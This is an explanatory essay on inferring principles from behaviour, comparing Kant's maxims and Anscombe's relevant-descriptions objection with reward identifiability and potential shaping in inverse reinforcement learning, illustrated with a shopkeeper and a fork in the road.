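# Inferring the principle behind demonstrated behaviour, in Kantian ethics and machine learning

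## What it means to recover a principle from behaviour

People often try to infer a general rule from a few particular acts. An apprentice watches a craftsman, an economist studies a record of purchases, and an engineer trains a car on recordings of human drivers. In each case a learner (the person or system drawing the inference) looks for the principle or goal behind the behaviour of a demonstrator (the person or system observed). But any finite record of behaviour fits many principles, and principles that agree about everything in the record may recommend quite different acts outside it. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Moral philosophers met a version of it in Immanuel Kant's ethics, where the rightness of an act depends on the principle the agent acted on. Computer scientists met another when they tried to infer goals from behaviour so that machines could pursue them.

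One of Kant's own examples serves for both. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he describes a shopkeeper whose customer is too inexperienced to know what things cost. The shopkeeper could overcharge and doesn't. Like other prudent traders in a busy town he keeps one price for everyone, so that a child buys from him as cheaply as an adult. At least three principles fit what he does:

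- the maxim of honesty: charge every customer the fair price, because one owes it to them;
- the maxim of custom: charge every customer the fair price, in order to keep their custom;
- the maxim of detection: charge the fair price whenever someone might catch an overcharge, in order to escape the penalty.

Kant's own list of the shopkeeper's possible motives is duty, fondness for his customers and self-interest. He dismisses fondness because there is no reason to assume it, and concludes that the shopkeeper acted only from self-interest. The maxim of detection is an addition to Kant's list. It separates the fear of being fined from the fear of losing customers, which is useful because traders with these two motives will sometimes behave differently, though neither cares about honesty.

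Kant can state the shopkeeper's motive because he invented the shopkeeper. His main evidence for it is that the man's advantage required a fair price, which would be equally true of an honest shopkeeper in the same street. Later in the *Groundwork* he is much more cautious, arguing that experience can never establish with certainty that a dutiful act rested on duty alone. A hidden impulse of self-love may have caused the act, and even the agent cannot rule this out by self-examination. His general reason is that experience can show only that we did not perceive a cause, which does not prove that the cause was absent.

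### Maxims and the universal law test

Kant defines a maxim as the subjective principle of volition, the principle on which a particular person does act, whereas a law is a principle on which every rational being ought to act. *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (O'Neill, 2004) more plainly calls the maxim of an act "the principle on which one sees oneself as acting". Its example is a person who decides to give a tenth of this year's income to famine relief, and whose maxim is to tithe for that purpose. Kant's examples suggest that maxims have roughly the form "in circumstances C, do A for end E". In one of them, a man who needs money makes it his principle to borrow with a promise of repayment whenever he believes himself in distress, although he knows he will never repay.

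Scholars agree on little beyond this. *Recent Work on Kantian Maxims*, a two-part survey (Gressis 2010), distinguishes eight accounts of what a maxim is. The rough outline is enough here, as long as it includes both the circumstances and the end as parts of the maxim. The shopkeeper's three candidate maxims prescribe the same act and differ only in the circumstances and end they specify.

Kant's universal law test applies to maxims, not to acts alone. An agent states his maxim, imagines it as a law that everyone follows, and considers whether he can will to live under that law while acting on the maxim himself. A maxim can fail in two ways. Some maxims cannot be conceived as universal laws without contradiction. Kant's main example is the false promise. If everyone in need made promises they did not intend to keep, nobody would believe such promises, so a man could no longer borrow money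 by making one. Other maxims could hold as universal laws, but a rational agent could not will that they do. A prosperous man's maxim of never helping anyone fails in this second way, because he would be willing a law under which nobody would give him the help he may one day need.

The test gives different results for the shopkeeper's candidate maxims. The maxim of honesty passes easily. The maxim of custom also seems to pass, because a world in which all traders price fairly to keep their customers is conceivable, and ordinary commerce is not far from it. Kant would still deny the act moral worth, because he thinks worth depends on acting from duty, but he would not call it wrong. The maxim of detection does worse, because it implies overcharging when nobody will notice. If every trader did that, customers who could not check a price would stop trusting prices, and overcharging the inexperienced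 depends on that trust. Kant does not discuss this case, and the contradiction is a little less clear than with promises, since a hungry customer may have to buy bread from a trader she distrusts. But the parallel is close enough to show that the same sale at the same price may be admirable, merely permissible or an instance of a wrongful policy, depending on a principle that nobody in the shop can see.

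### Policies, reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the standard framework, which economists also use. A state is a description of the situation at the moment of choice. In the shop, it might record who the customer is, whether she can judge the price and who else is listening. An action is one of the available choices, such as charging a fair price or an inflated one. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, such as the chance that an overcharged child's mother tells the neighbours. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The shopkeeper's policy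 is a complete table of what he would charge each sort of customer in each sort of company, without his reasons for charging it.

O'Neill also describes a maxim as a person's "policy", in the everyday sense of a settled resolution that the person could put into words. This report uses "policy" only in its technical sense, to mean the table of choices.

A reward function scores states and actions, and represents what the agent is after. The agent's aim, in this framework, is to choose a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

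V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose the shopkeeper cares only about money. A regular customer brings him a profit of 1 coin per visit, an overcharge would bring 2 coins more today, and β is 0.9. The customer's future visits are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 coins to him now. If an overcharge would drive her away for good with probability q, it costs him 9q coins on average and gains him 2, so he does better by charging fairly whenever q is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. In a busy town where customers talk, q is well above that, and he charges everyone the fair price.

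A second reward function ignores money and gives 1 point for every fair price and none for an inflated one. It makes the same conduct optimal in the same town. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from this conduct and works back towards the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The learner typically has a log of states, actions and the states that followed. Kang (2026) stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the rewards never appear in the log. The shopkeeper's two reward functions show that the answer need not be unique, and theorems in this literature establish how large the set of answers is.

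### Three things a learner might recover

"Recovering the principle" can mean predicting what the demonstrator will do in familiar situations. A learner can often do this without identifying a principle. It can copy the policy directly, which researchers call imitation learning. Someone who has watched a thousand sales will predict the next one well, whatever maxim the seller acts on. A learner can also make such predictions from inferred rewards. Rawat and Rust mention a model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers that correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing.

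It is harder to predict behaviour in new situations. The shopkeeper's maxims agree in the busy market and come apart elsewhere:

| Situation | Honesty | Custom | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular customer in a busy market | Fair price | Fair price | Fair price |
| The shop's last day of trading, with an inspector in town | Fair price | No reason against overcharging | Fair price |
| A lone traveller who cannot check the price and will never return | Fair price | No reason against overcharging | No reason against overcharging |

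The last two rows are distinguishing situations, in which principles that have agreed so far recommend different acts. Kant uses the same idea. He remarks that abandoning a maxim of prudence can sometimes be very advantageous, which means that prudence and duty sometimes recommend different acts. He also imagines a philanthropist who has always enjoyed helping people, loses that enjoyment through grief, and goes on helping from duty alone.

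An inferred reward is also most useful to economists and engineers in new situations. In their survey, Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past records could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish buyers wanted under the existing tax, and used those preferences to compute what they would buy under others. Rawat and Rust also warn that this approach can go wrong. A self-driving car may perform well in the city but fail on country roads if its designers inferred its reward from city traffic without separating what drivers wanted from how city traffic behaves.

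A reward function can fit behaviour perfectly and still predict it badly in new circumstances. In the version of the theory that Rawat and Rust use, agents choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they do not always take the best one. Suppose a learner sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator takes it. If a shopkeeper charges fairly 99 times in 100, a fair price gets a reward of about −0.01 and an inflated one about −4.6. The exponentials of these rewards are the original probabilities, which add up to 1. The value of being in any state is the logarithm of that sum, which is zero, so future states add nothing to the value of an action. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it. If the shopkeeper moved to a port full of passing travellers, a learner relying on it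 would still expect 99 fair prices in 100, even if the shopkeeper had only ever cared about repeat custom.

Finally, recovering the principle can mean knowing what the agent in fact acted on. Kant's ethics requires this knowledge, and successful prediction does not guarantee it, even in new situations. Suppose the shopkeeper occasionally charges too much, for no visible reason. Economists usually explain this by private influences on his preferences, such as a headache or an unpaid bill, that the observer cannot see. In a common machine learning model, he chooses partly at random because his objective includes a bonus for keeping his choices varied. Kang proves that, under suitable assumptions about the scale and distribution of the private influences, the two models yield the same probabilities of action from the same reward function. The proof does not depend on any particular transition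 probabilities, so observing him in a different town would not distinguish the models either. Both would predict his behaviour equally well everywhere, but at most one would be right about how he came to overcharge.

Knowing the maxim does not guarantee good predictions either, because the learner also needs to know the agent's beliefs. A learner might know for certain that the shopkeeper prices fairly to keep his customers, and still mispredict what he charges a traveller, because the shopkeeper wrongly believes that travellers come back.

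The purpose determines which kind of recovery matters. The two uses Ng and Russell named for their method were helping an apprentice acquire skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. A shopkeeper's apprentice needs to know what to charge, including on days unlike those he has watched, while a biographer, a judge or a Kantian wants to know why the shopkeeper charged what he did.

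### Two questions about descriptions

Any sale has many true descriptions. The shopkeeper sold sugar to a child, quoted the price on the slate, passed up an easy gain, protected his reputation and dealt honestly with someone who could not check. Stating his maxim means selecting from these descriptions, and two different questions can guide the selection.

One question is which description of the act matters when we judge it morally. The relevant description is the one that belongs in the maxim when we apply the universal law test. The Kantian debate began with this question, when Elizabeth Anscombe objected that the test is useless until someone stipulates which descriptions are relevant. The other question is which description Kant's shopkeeper acted under. The answer is a fact about his mind, though it may be hard to find.

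A person's own description of his act can differ from the one that matters morally. A trader who adds a penny to a child's bill may think of himself as rounding up, when what matters morally is that he took advantage of someone who could not count. He may also have had it firmly in mind that he was selling the last of the old sugar, which is irrelevant to judging his honesty. O'Neill insists that Kant's Formula of the End in Itself, which forbids treating people merely as means, applies to the intention on which a person really acts, not to a "prettified version" that he may avow. The same should hold for the universal law test, since Kant defines a maxim as the principle on which the person does act. Knowing that this is the maxim to test does not by itself show an observer how to find it.

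A learner is trying to find out what the demonstrator was doing, which is the question about the agent's mind. But to answer it, the learner will often need some answer to the moral question too. The record of sales fits an unlimited number of descriptions, including absurd ones about the weather or the colour of the customer's hat, and the learner has to decide which to take seriously. If the demonstrator is honest, or is trying to teach honesty, the descriptions he acts under will tend to be ones that matter to fair dealing. A learner with no idea that it matters whether a customer can check the price may never consider the maxim of honesty.

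In inverse reinforcement learning, the same dependence appears before any inference starts. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of states and actions. The researcher lists the features in advance, and the method estimates only their weights. Rawat and Rust note that such lists inevitably miss factors the demonstrator cared about. If the list for the shop includes price, profit and time of day, and neither the list nor the state records whether the customer could check the price, no amount of data will show that the shopkeeper took special care with customers who couldn't check it. By choosing the features, the researcher has already answered part of the question about descriptions, perhaps without noticing.

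A learner studying a demonstrator with no moral concerns, such as a chess program, can ignore moral relevance, though it still needs some idea of which features of a position matter. Considering moral relevance can also mislead an observer. One who charitably assumes that people act under the descriptions that matter morally will credit Kant's shopkeeper with honesty, even though the evidence fits self-interest just as well.

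### Where maxims and reward functions differ

A reward function in machine learning resembles a maxim in Kantian ethics. Both are general, both apply beyond the observed acts, and in both cases several candidates fit the same record of behaviour. They are similar enough that the problems of inferring them can be compared, but they differ in several ways.

The most serious difference is that a maxim belongs to the agent's own thinking. In the *Groundwork*, Kant holds that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws. A maxim is a principle that the agent represents in this way, whereas a reward function need not be represented by the agent whose behaviour it describes. A learner can fit one to a foraging animal or a whole population of drivers, and it may summarise their behaviour very well even if nothing inside the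 animal or the drivers corresponds to it. The logarithmic reward is such a summary. Some systems do contain an explicit reward that steers their choices or their training, as when a chess program earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but a good fit to behaviour is not evidence that the demonstrator contains one.

A maxim also contains more than a reward function does. "Charge the fair price in a busy town in order to keep custom" includes a circumstance, a means and an end. A reward function for the same shopkeeper specifies only that he values income. The circumstances are in the state description, the connection between fair prices and loyal customers is in the transition probabilities (or his beliefs about them), and the decision to charge fairly is in the policy. A better counterpart to the maxim would therefore combine a reward function, a set of beliefs and the part of the policy that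 they jointly support. This fits Kant's own definition, which says that a maxim reflects the conditions of the person who holds it, including that person's ignorance.

In another respect, a maxim contains less than a reward function. It applies only to its own circumstances, so a person can hold many maxims without having ranked them against one another. A reward function scores every action in every state. When a learner fits one to the shopkeeper's sales, the function also has implications for how he would price goods in a famine, which he may never have considered.

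Duty fits the reward framework worst. Suppose a learner represents a shopkeeper's maxim of honesty by giving each fair price a reward worth 5 coins. The modelled shopkeeper will then overcharge when doing so would gain him 6. Kant holds that respect for the law either outweighs inclination or excludes it from consideration, and a finite reward can do neither if the possible gains from overcharging are unlimited. An engineer can come closer by removing overcharging from the available actions. But then the reward function no longer represents honesty, and a learner who looks for it there will infer that the shopkeeper cares only about money, which doesn't explain why he never cheats.

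## Anscombe's objection that one act has many true descriptions

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) criticises Kant in a few sentences, among complaints about the other best-known modern moral philosophers. She wrote that Kant's convictions about lying were so intense that it never occurred to him that a lie might have a relevant description other than "just a lie", such as a lie told in such-and-such circumstances. She therefore called his rule about universalising maxims "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of the act. Her remark about Kant's convictions may be unfair to him, but her objection to his rule doesn't depend on it.

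She made a parallel charge against the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who judged conduct by its contribution to happiness. On her reading, Mill told people to follow an established principle, such as the one against theft, when an act falls under that principle alone. They should calculate the particular consequences only when the act falls under no principle, or under several that conflict. But a person who takes a neighbour's boat to reach a drowning man is stealing, borrowing and rescuing. Anscombe argues that almost any act that falls under one principle also falls under others when it is described differently. People therefore can't use Mill's instructions to decide when to follow a principle and when to calculate.

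### The argument in steps

Anscombe did not spell the argument out. Timmons (1997), in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, does so in four steps:

1. To apply the universal law test, an agent has to state the maxim of the act.
2. To state the maxim, the agent has to describe the act and its circumstances.
3. Any act and its circumstances have a great many true descriptions.
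4. So a maxim may include details that don't matter morally and leave out details that do.

The test can pass an act under one true description and fail it under another, so without a principled way to choose between descriptions, it gives inconsistent verdicts on the same act. Timmons adds that every test that judges an act under a general description faces this difficulty, and he thinks Kant's ethics has the means to solve it.

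Another passage in Anscombe's paper suggests why an agent can't avoid the problem by putting in every detail. A grocer has potatoes carted to a customer's house and left there. In normal circumstances, those facts make it true that he supplied her with potatoes. That helps to make it true that she owes him money, and if she dodges the debt, she is dishonest. Each of these descriptions rests on plainer facts, but the plainer facts never guarantee it, because the circumstances might be exceptional. For example, the grocer might only have been storing the potatoes at her house. No one can list all the exceptions in advance, since it is always possible to imagine a further circumstance that would change the correct description. The agent therefore can't give a complete description and has to select what to include.

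### A false promise

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, the maxim of making a false promise when short of money fails the universal law test, because lenders would stop believing such promises. If Kant's borrower dreamt of a heron the night before, his act has a second true description, which suggests the maxim "when short of money on the morning after dreaming of a heron, make a false promise". If one would-be borrower in a thousand has had such a dream, universalising this maxim would cost lenders about one loan in a thousand. They would accept that loss, as they accept losses from borrowers who die or go bankrupt, and would go on believing promises to repay. The dreamer would still get his money, so his maxim could be a universal law without contradiction.

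A defender of Kant can reply that everyone, including lenders, would know a universal law, so lenders would refuse to lend in exactly the circumstances the maxim specifies. This is a good reply to maxims whose details a lender can check, such as the date or the colour of the borrower's coat, but it fails here because a lender cannot check what someone dreamed.

Derek Parfit called this kind of difficulty the rarity objection. His example, quoted in the blog post *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), is a thief whose maxim is to steal wallets from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief could will this as a universal law, since it would hardly ever apply to anyone else. Parfit's remedy is to test a morally relevant description of the act instead of the agent's maxim. Such a description would omit details like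 the strawberries, and might be that the thief steals from someone no richer than himself, merely for amusement. The post points out that this remedy requires a view about which facts are morally relevant before the test begins, so the test cannot be the ultimate source of that view. A reader commented that a Kantian might just accept some sense of moral relevance as basic. Perhaps so, but anyone applying the test would still need that sense beforehand.

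The loan itself fits both maxims. People very probably don't borrow money on principles about herons, so the heron maxim is unrealistic, as Parfit admits his thief is. But an observer who rules it out for that reason is relying on what he already believes about how people think.

### A lie to a murderer

The best-known dispute over descriptions in Kant's ethics concerns a more realistic case. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is pursuing is hiding in our house. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, published that year, Kant accepted that this was his view. He argued that a householder who cannot avoid answering yes or no must still tell the truth. A lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer, but it would wrong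 humanity in general by making declarations less credible and so weakening every right that rests on a contract. He added that even someone who asks for time to consider possible exceptions is already a potential liar.

Kant had thought about lies under fuller descriptions, although this looks like the blindness that Anscombe described. *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer, 2026) reprints a list of puzzles from the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which Kant published in the same year as his reply to Constant. In these puzzles, Kant asks whether "your obedient servant" at the end of a letter counts as a lie, given that it deceives nobody, and whether one may tell a touchy author what he expects to hear about his book. According to *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025), Kant had even allowed untrue statements in certain extreme cases in his lectures of the 1770s.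 So by 1797 he knew that one could describe the householder's lie as a lie that saves a friend, but he denied that the addition made any difference. His critics wanted a reason for that denial, and the universal law test doesn't obviously supply one.

When other philosophers apply the test to this lie, small changes in the description can change the result. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, holds that a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. Lies in general fail, because a lie works only while most people in similar situations say what they think. But a lie to a murderer who hides his intentions passes the test. He assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer, so he would expect a true answer even if everyone lied to known murderers. If he had announced his purpose, he would expect a lie and disbelieve it.

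| Maxim | Would the lie still work if everyone acted on the maxim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to get what one wants | No, because nobody would believe anyone | Fails |
| Lie to a murderer who hides his purpose, to save a friend | Yes, because he thinks nobody has recognised him | Passes |
| Lie to a murderer who has announced his purpose, to save a friend | No, because he would expect a lie | Fails |

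Timmermann finds it hard to believe that permission to lie should depend on the murderer's deceit. In older versions of the story the pursuer comes in openly, sword in hand, and it would be odd if his honesty protected him from being lied to. This seems right, because the verdict would then change with whether the murderer has announced himself, which has little to do with why the friend deserves protection.

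The paper *Kantian Maxims and Lying* reverses it again, by arguing that a Kantian maxim states the circumstances an agent is really in, not those he believes he is in. The universal law would then be that everyone questioned by a murderer lies to him, whether or not they have recognised him. The murderer knows what he is, so he would expect a lie from anyone he asked, and the householder's maxim would fail even if the murderer had hidden his purpose. Timmons thinks that a maxim of lying to a would-be murderer to save an innocent person can "presumably" become a universal law, and he doesn't require the murderer to have hidden anything. These philosophers all leave irrelevant details out of the maxim, but they disagree about which reasonable description to test.

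### Emptiness and rigidity

Critics have long accused Kant's ethics of being empty. Hegel called it an empty formalism, and Mill wrote that Kant failed "almost grotesquely" to derive any actual duty from his principle. Critics have also said that it is rigid and forbids lying whatever the circumstances. In her introduction to the second edition of *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill remarks that the two charges are incompatible, since a theory that prescribes nothing definite cannot prescribe anything rigidly.

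Anscombe's objection helps to explain why critics have called Kant's test both empty and rigid. Critics who let the agent choose any true description will find that the test permits almost anything, since some rare detail will usually rescue the maxim, and will conclude that the test is empty. Those who accept Kant's own broad descriptions, with "a lie" as the whole description of what the householder does, will find it rigid. O'Neill considers whether critics might mean that the foundations of Kant's theory are empty and its practical demands are rigid, and answers that foundations with no content could not support rigid demands. She is right, but the demands could have come from somewhere else. If Kant supplied the broad descriptions himself, they could have made his conclusions rigid even if his rule is empty without them.

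### Listing the options

O'Neill met the same difficulty outside Kant's ethics. As a graduate student at Harvard in the late 1960s, she attended a seminar in which Robert Nozick and his students worked through *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa on the theory of rational choice. That theory represents a decision as a choice from a set of options whose outcomes differ in value. She liked the neatness of its models at first, but after a few months she decided that they relied on the simplistic assumption that one can list all "the options" an agent faces. Listing them means choosing descriptions of what the agent could do, so she thought the worry behind Anscombe's criticism of Kant and Mill applied to this assumption too.

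Her recollection bears on a claim, which Timmons takes from the philosopher David Lyons, that the simplest kind of utilitarianism avoids the problem. This theory judges each act directly by its effects on happiness, which are the same however anyone describes the act. That is true of an act already under consideration, but a utilitarian who wants to know whether it was the best one available must compare it with the alternatives, and somebody has to say what those were. Kant allowed his householder only "yes" and "no". Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on Kant's essay, recounts that Augustine, discussing a similar case some fourteen centuries earlier, had recommended a third answer, that one knows where the man is but will never point him out. This answer gives the householder an option besides lying and betraying a friend.

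### States, actions and features

A learner that infers rewards from behaviour also depends on descriptions chosen in advance. Someone has to list the features, decide which situations count as the same state, and decide what counts as an action. These choices determine how the behaviour is described, as the wording of a maxim does for an act in Kant's test.

Suppose a shopkeeper charges every local customer a fair price and overcharges every traveller, and a log of 100 sales includes 80 to locals and 20 to travellers. If the state doesn't record where customers come from, the data show a man who charges fairly 80 times in 100 for no visible reason. In the model where the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, and ignoring future sales, a fair price then has a reward ln(80/20), or about 1.4, higher than an inflated one. The shopkeeper appears to have a moderate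 taste for fairness and occasional lapses. If the state does record where customers come from, the apparent lapses follow a rule, which is to cheat exactly those customers who won't come back. The two descriptions also lead to different predictions in a port where 90 customers in 100 are travellers. A learner with the coarser description still predicts 80 fair prices in 100 sales, whereas the shopkeeper will charge only 10.

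The choice of actions matters as much. If the log records only the price charged for a pound of sugar, a shopkeeper who charges the right price but puts fifteen ounces in the bag will look honest. The learner's list of possible actions doesn't include giving short weight, so it cannot detect this, however many sales are recorded in the same way.

Adding detail also has a drawback. A learner that records the minute of each sale, the weather and the customer's hat may never see the same state twice. It can then fit the whole log perfectly by assigning a separate reward to each recorded sale, but those rewards give it no guidance on the next customer. The maxim about the heron has the same problem, since it fits the case and covers almost nothing else. The coarse description has the opposite problem, because it treats locals and travellers alike, much as Kant treated every lie as just a lie.

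The comparison with Kant's test is limited because a learner can check some of its descriptions against evidence. It can set aside part of the log, fit one model that separates locals from travellers and another that doesn't, and see which better predicts the sales it set aside. In this shop the answer would be clear after a few dozen sales. A Kantian who wonders whether the murderer's concealment belongs in the maxim has no comparable check, since no record of behaviour shows which details matter morally. But the learner's check works only for differences that somebody chose to record and that affected the recorded behaviour. If no traveller has yet come to the shop, a model that distinguishes travellers from locals will predict no better than one that doesn't.

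Anscombe's objection therefore shows that a learner never infers a principle from behaviour alone. Two learners can watch the same sales, use the same method, make no calculation errors and still attribute different principles to the shopkeeper, because they described the sales differently. Some descriptions may still be better than others, and someone may be able to find the right one. Anscombe said that Kant's rule was useless *without* stipulations, which leaves room for someone to supply them. O'Neill answered in 1975 that the agent's maxim already settles the description, while Barbara Herman and Timmons hold that whoever applies the test must bring some standard of moral relevance to it.

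The objection also leaves open how much uncertainty would remain if everyone agreed on the description. In a busy town, a shopkeeper who wants only money and one who wants only to charge fair prices would still behave identically, so a learner would need more than the right description of what they did to tell them apart.

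## The sceptical case from inverse reinforcement learning

Suppose a learner has a complete and agreed list of the situations that can arise in the shop and the prices the shopkeeper could charge, so there is no question about how to describe what it sees. It knows how customers respond to each price. It also knows the shopkeeper's whole policy, which is what he would charge in every situation, including those that have never come up. No real learner knows this much, yet several theorems in inverse reinforcement learning show that even this learner can't work out what the shopkeeper wants.

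### Rewards that fit trivially

As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* remarks, a reward function that gives 0 for everything is always a possible solution to the learner's problem. Every policy earns a total of 0 under it, so every policy is optimal. Changing the scale of a reward also doesn't change which policy is best. The shopkeeper's best policy is the same if his reward counts pennies instead of coins, or if every action earns him 5 extra points.

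These results matter little, because nobody needs to know whether the shopkeeper thinks in pennies or coins, and a learner can exclude the zero reward by requiring that the observed policy do better than its rivals. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first described every reward for which a given policy is optimal, and then looked for one under which the policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives the learner a definite answer, but there is no reason to think people care as strongly as possible about whatever they do.

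A perfectly consistent demonstrator's reward is harder to infer, because he shows only which action he prefers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that his behaviour can be explained by assigning any positive reward to the action he takes in each situation and 0 to the others. The shopkeeper who never overcharges may prefer fair dealing only slightly, or so strongly that no sum of money could outweigh it. His record also doesn't show whether he was attracted to one thing or repelled by another. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A.

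The learner can infer more when the shopkeeper occasionally makes mistakes. In the exponential model of choice from the earlier examples, which researchers call noisily rational, the learner can use the rate of his lapses to infer how much more he values a fair price than an inflated one. The general form of the model first divides each value by λ, which measures how noisy the choices are and was 1 in those examples. The zero reward no longer fits a shopkeeper who usually charges fairly, because a noisily rational shopkeeper with that reward would charge the two prices equally often. The scale of the rewards now matters, but only relative to λ. Doubling both the rewards and λ would not change the shopkeeper's behaviour, so the learner needs to know λ independently to infer the scale.

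### Potential shaping

Even with λ known, a large family of rewards fits the same policy. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the true reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that action a may lead to, and β is the discount factor. Researchers call this change potential shaping and Φ the potential.

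Shaping doesn't change the agent's choices. Over any sequence of states, it adds −Φ(s₀) + βΦ(s₁) − βΦ(s₁) + β²Φ(s₂) − … to the total reward, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). That term depends on the starting state but not on the action taken there, so it changes the value of every action by the same amount. If Φ(s) is the value of being in state s under the true reward, shaping produces the logarithmic reward described earlier, which only restates how often the shopkeeper charges each price.

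The theorem also shows that two rewards yield the same noisily rational policy only if they differ by potential shaping, so there is no other ambiguity. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with a version published in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it in the terms of inverse reinforcement learning. They also counted the unknowns. In a shop with 10 states and 2 possible prices, the reward function has 20 numbers. The policy supplies only 10 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the two prices in each state add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers free, which matches the freedom to choose a value of Φ for each state.

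The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The reward depends only on the state and the action, and stays the same over time.
- The demonstrator maximises his expected discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of his choices, which measures how varied they are. Every action therefore has some positive probability.
- The learner knows the policy exactly, and also knows the transition probabilities, β and λ.

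Relaxing most of these assumptions would not help the learner much, even if they are unrealistic. Real learners have a limited record of behaviour and must estimate the rest, which makes the reward harder to identify. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also extends results of this kind to infinite sets of states and actions, so the shop need not be finite. Restricting the reward itself does help. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state, it can sometimes identify that reward up to a constant, depending on how actions lead from one state to another. But honesty concerns what the shopkeeper does in a situation, so a learner that adopts this restriction may exclude the maxim of honesty from the start.

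### A fork in the road

A small example shows what shaping can do. An agent stands at a fork, A. Going left leads to L and going right leads to R, and in either place the agent stays for ever with nothing more to decide. Its true reward is 1 for going right and 0 for everything else, and β is 0.9. Now let Φ be 10 at L and 0 at A and R. The formula gives this shaped reward:

- Going left earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.
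- Going right earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.
- Each later step at L earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.
- Each later step at R earns 0.

Under the shaped reward, an agent that goes left receives 9 points at once and loses 1 point at every later step. Discounted to the moment of choice, those losses total 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points, so going left is worth 0 overall, as it was under the true reward. Going right is worth 1 under both. With λ equal to 1, the agent goes right about 73% of the time under either reward, so no amount of watching this fork would let a learner tell the rewards apart.

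Then someone reroutes the roads, so that left leads to R and right leads to L. Under the true reward, going right is still better. Under the shaped reward, going left still brings 9 points, with no deductions at R. Going right brings 1 point, followed by deductions worth 9 at L.

| Reward and roads | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, original roads | 0 | 1 |
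| Shaped reward, original roads | 0 | 1 |
| True reward, rerouted roads | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward, rerouted roads | 9 | −8 |

A learner that had settled on the shaped reward would now be almost certain that the agent would go left, but the agent would still go right 73 times in 100. A shopkeeper who moves from a busy town to a port full of travellers faces a similar but milder change, because overcharging no longer empties the shop.

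### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that every reward that fits a noisily rational policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. An apprentice who will run the same shop in the same town can therefore use any of these rewards. The guarantee is weaker if the demonstrator never makes mistakes, because the behaviour then determines which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

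Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee fails if the transition probabilities change even slightly. Two rewards that both fit the original behaviour can then rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders in the new environment. This is a worst-case result, and a learner may still pick a suitable reward, but the learner cannot determine from the demonstrations whether it has done so.

One could attribute the trouble at the fork to how the shaped reward assigns points. It gives 9 points for the act of going left, although the loan was meant for an agent that arrives at L. If the 9 points depend on arriving there, an agent that goes right on the rerouted roads collects them before it starts the repayments, and going right is again the better choice. In general, shaping that depends on the state the agent actually reaches preserves the agent's preferences whatever the transition probabilities,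 as long as β stays the same.

But a learner that lets rewards depend on the state reached faces a further ambiguity. On the original roads, going left never led to R, so the learner could assign −100 or 100 to that event without affecting how well its reward fitted. After the rerouting, the event happens every time the agent goes left. Skalse and Abate describe a case in which the ambiguity involves only outcomes that have already occurred. On a slippery floor, an agent that steps right lands directly to the right, diagonally up to the right, or diagonally down to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each landing, and another takes away 1 point for landing directly to the right and gives 2 for landing diagonally. Both average 1 point for stepping right. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands directly to the right, the first gives 1 point and the second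 takes 1 away.

A change in the discount factor causes a similar failure. Suppose the learner gives the shaped reward to a machine with a discount factor of 0.8 and sends it to the original fork. The repayments are now worth only 4 points at the moment of choice, so going left is worth 9 − 4 = 5 points and going right is worth 1. The machine goes left, although the roads are the same as before.

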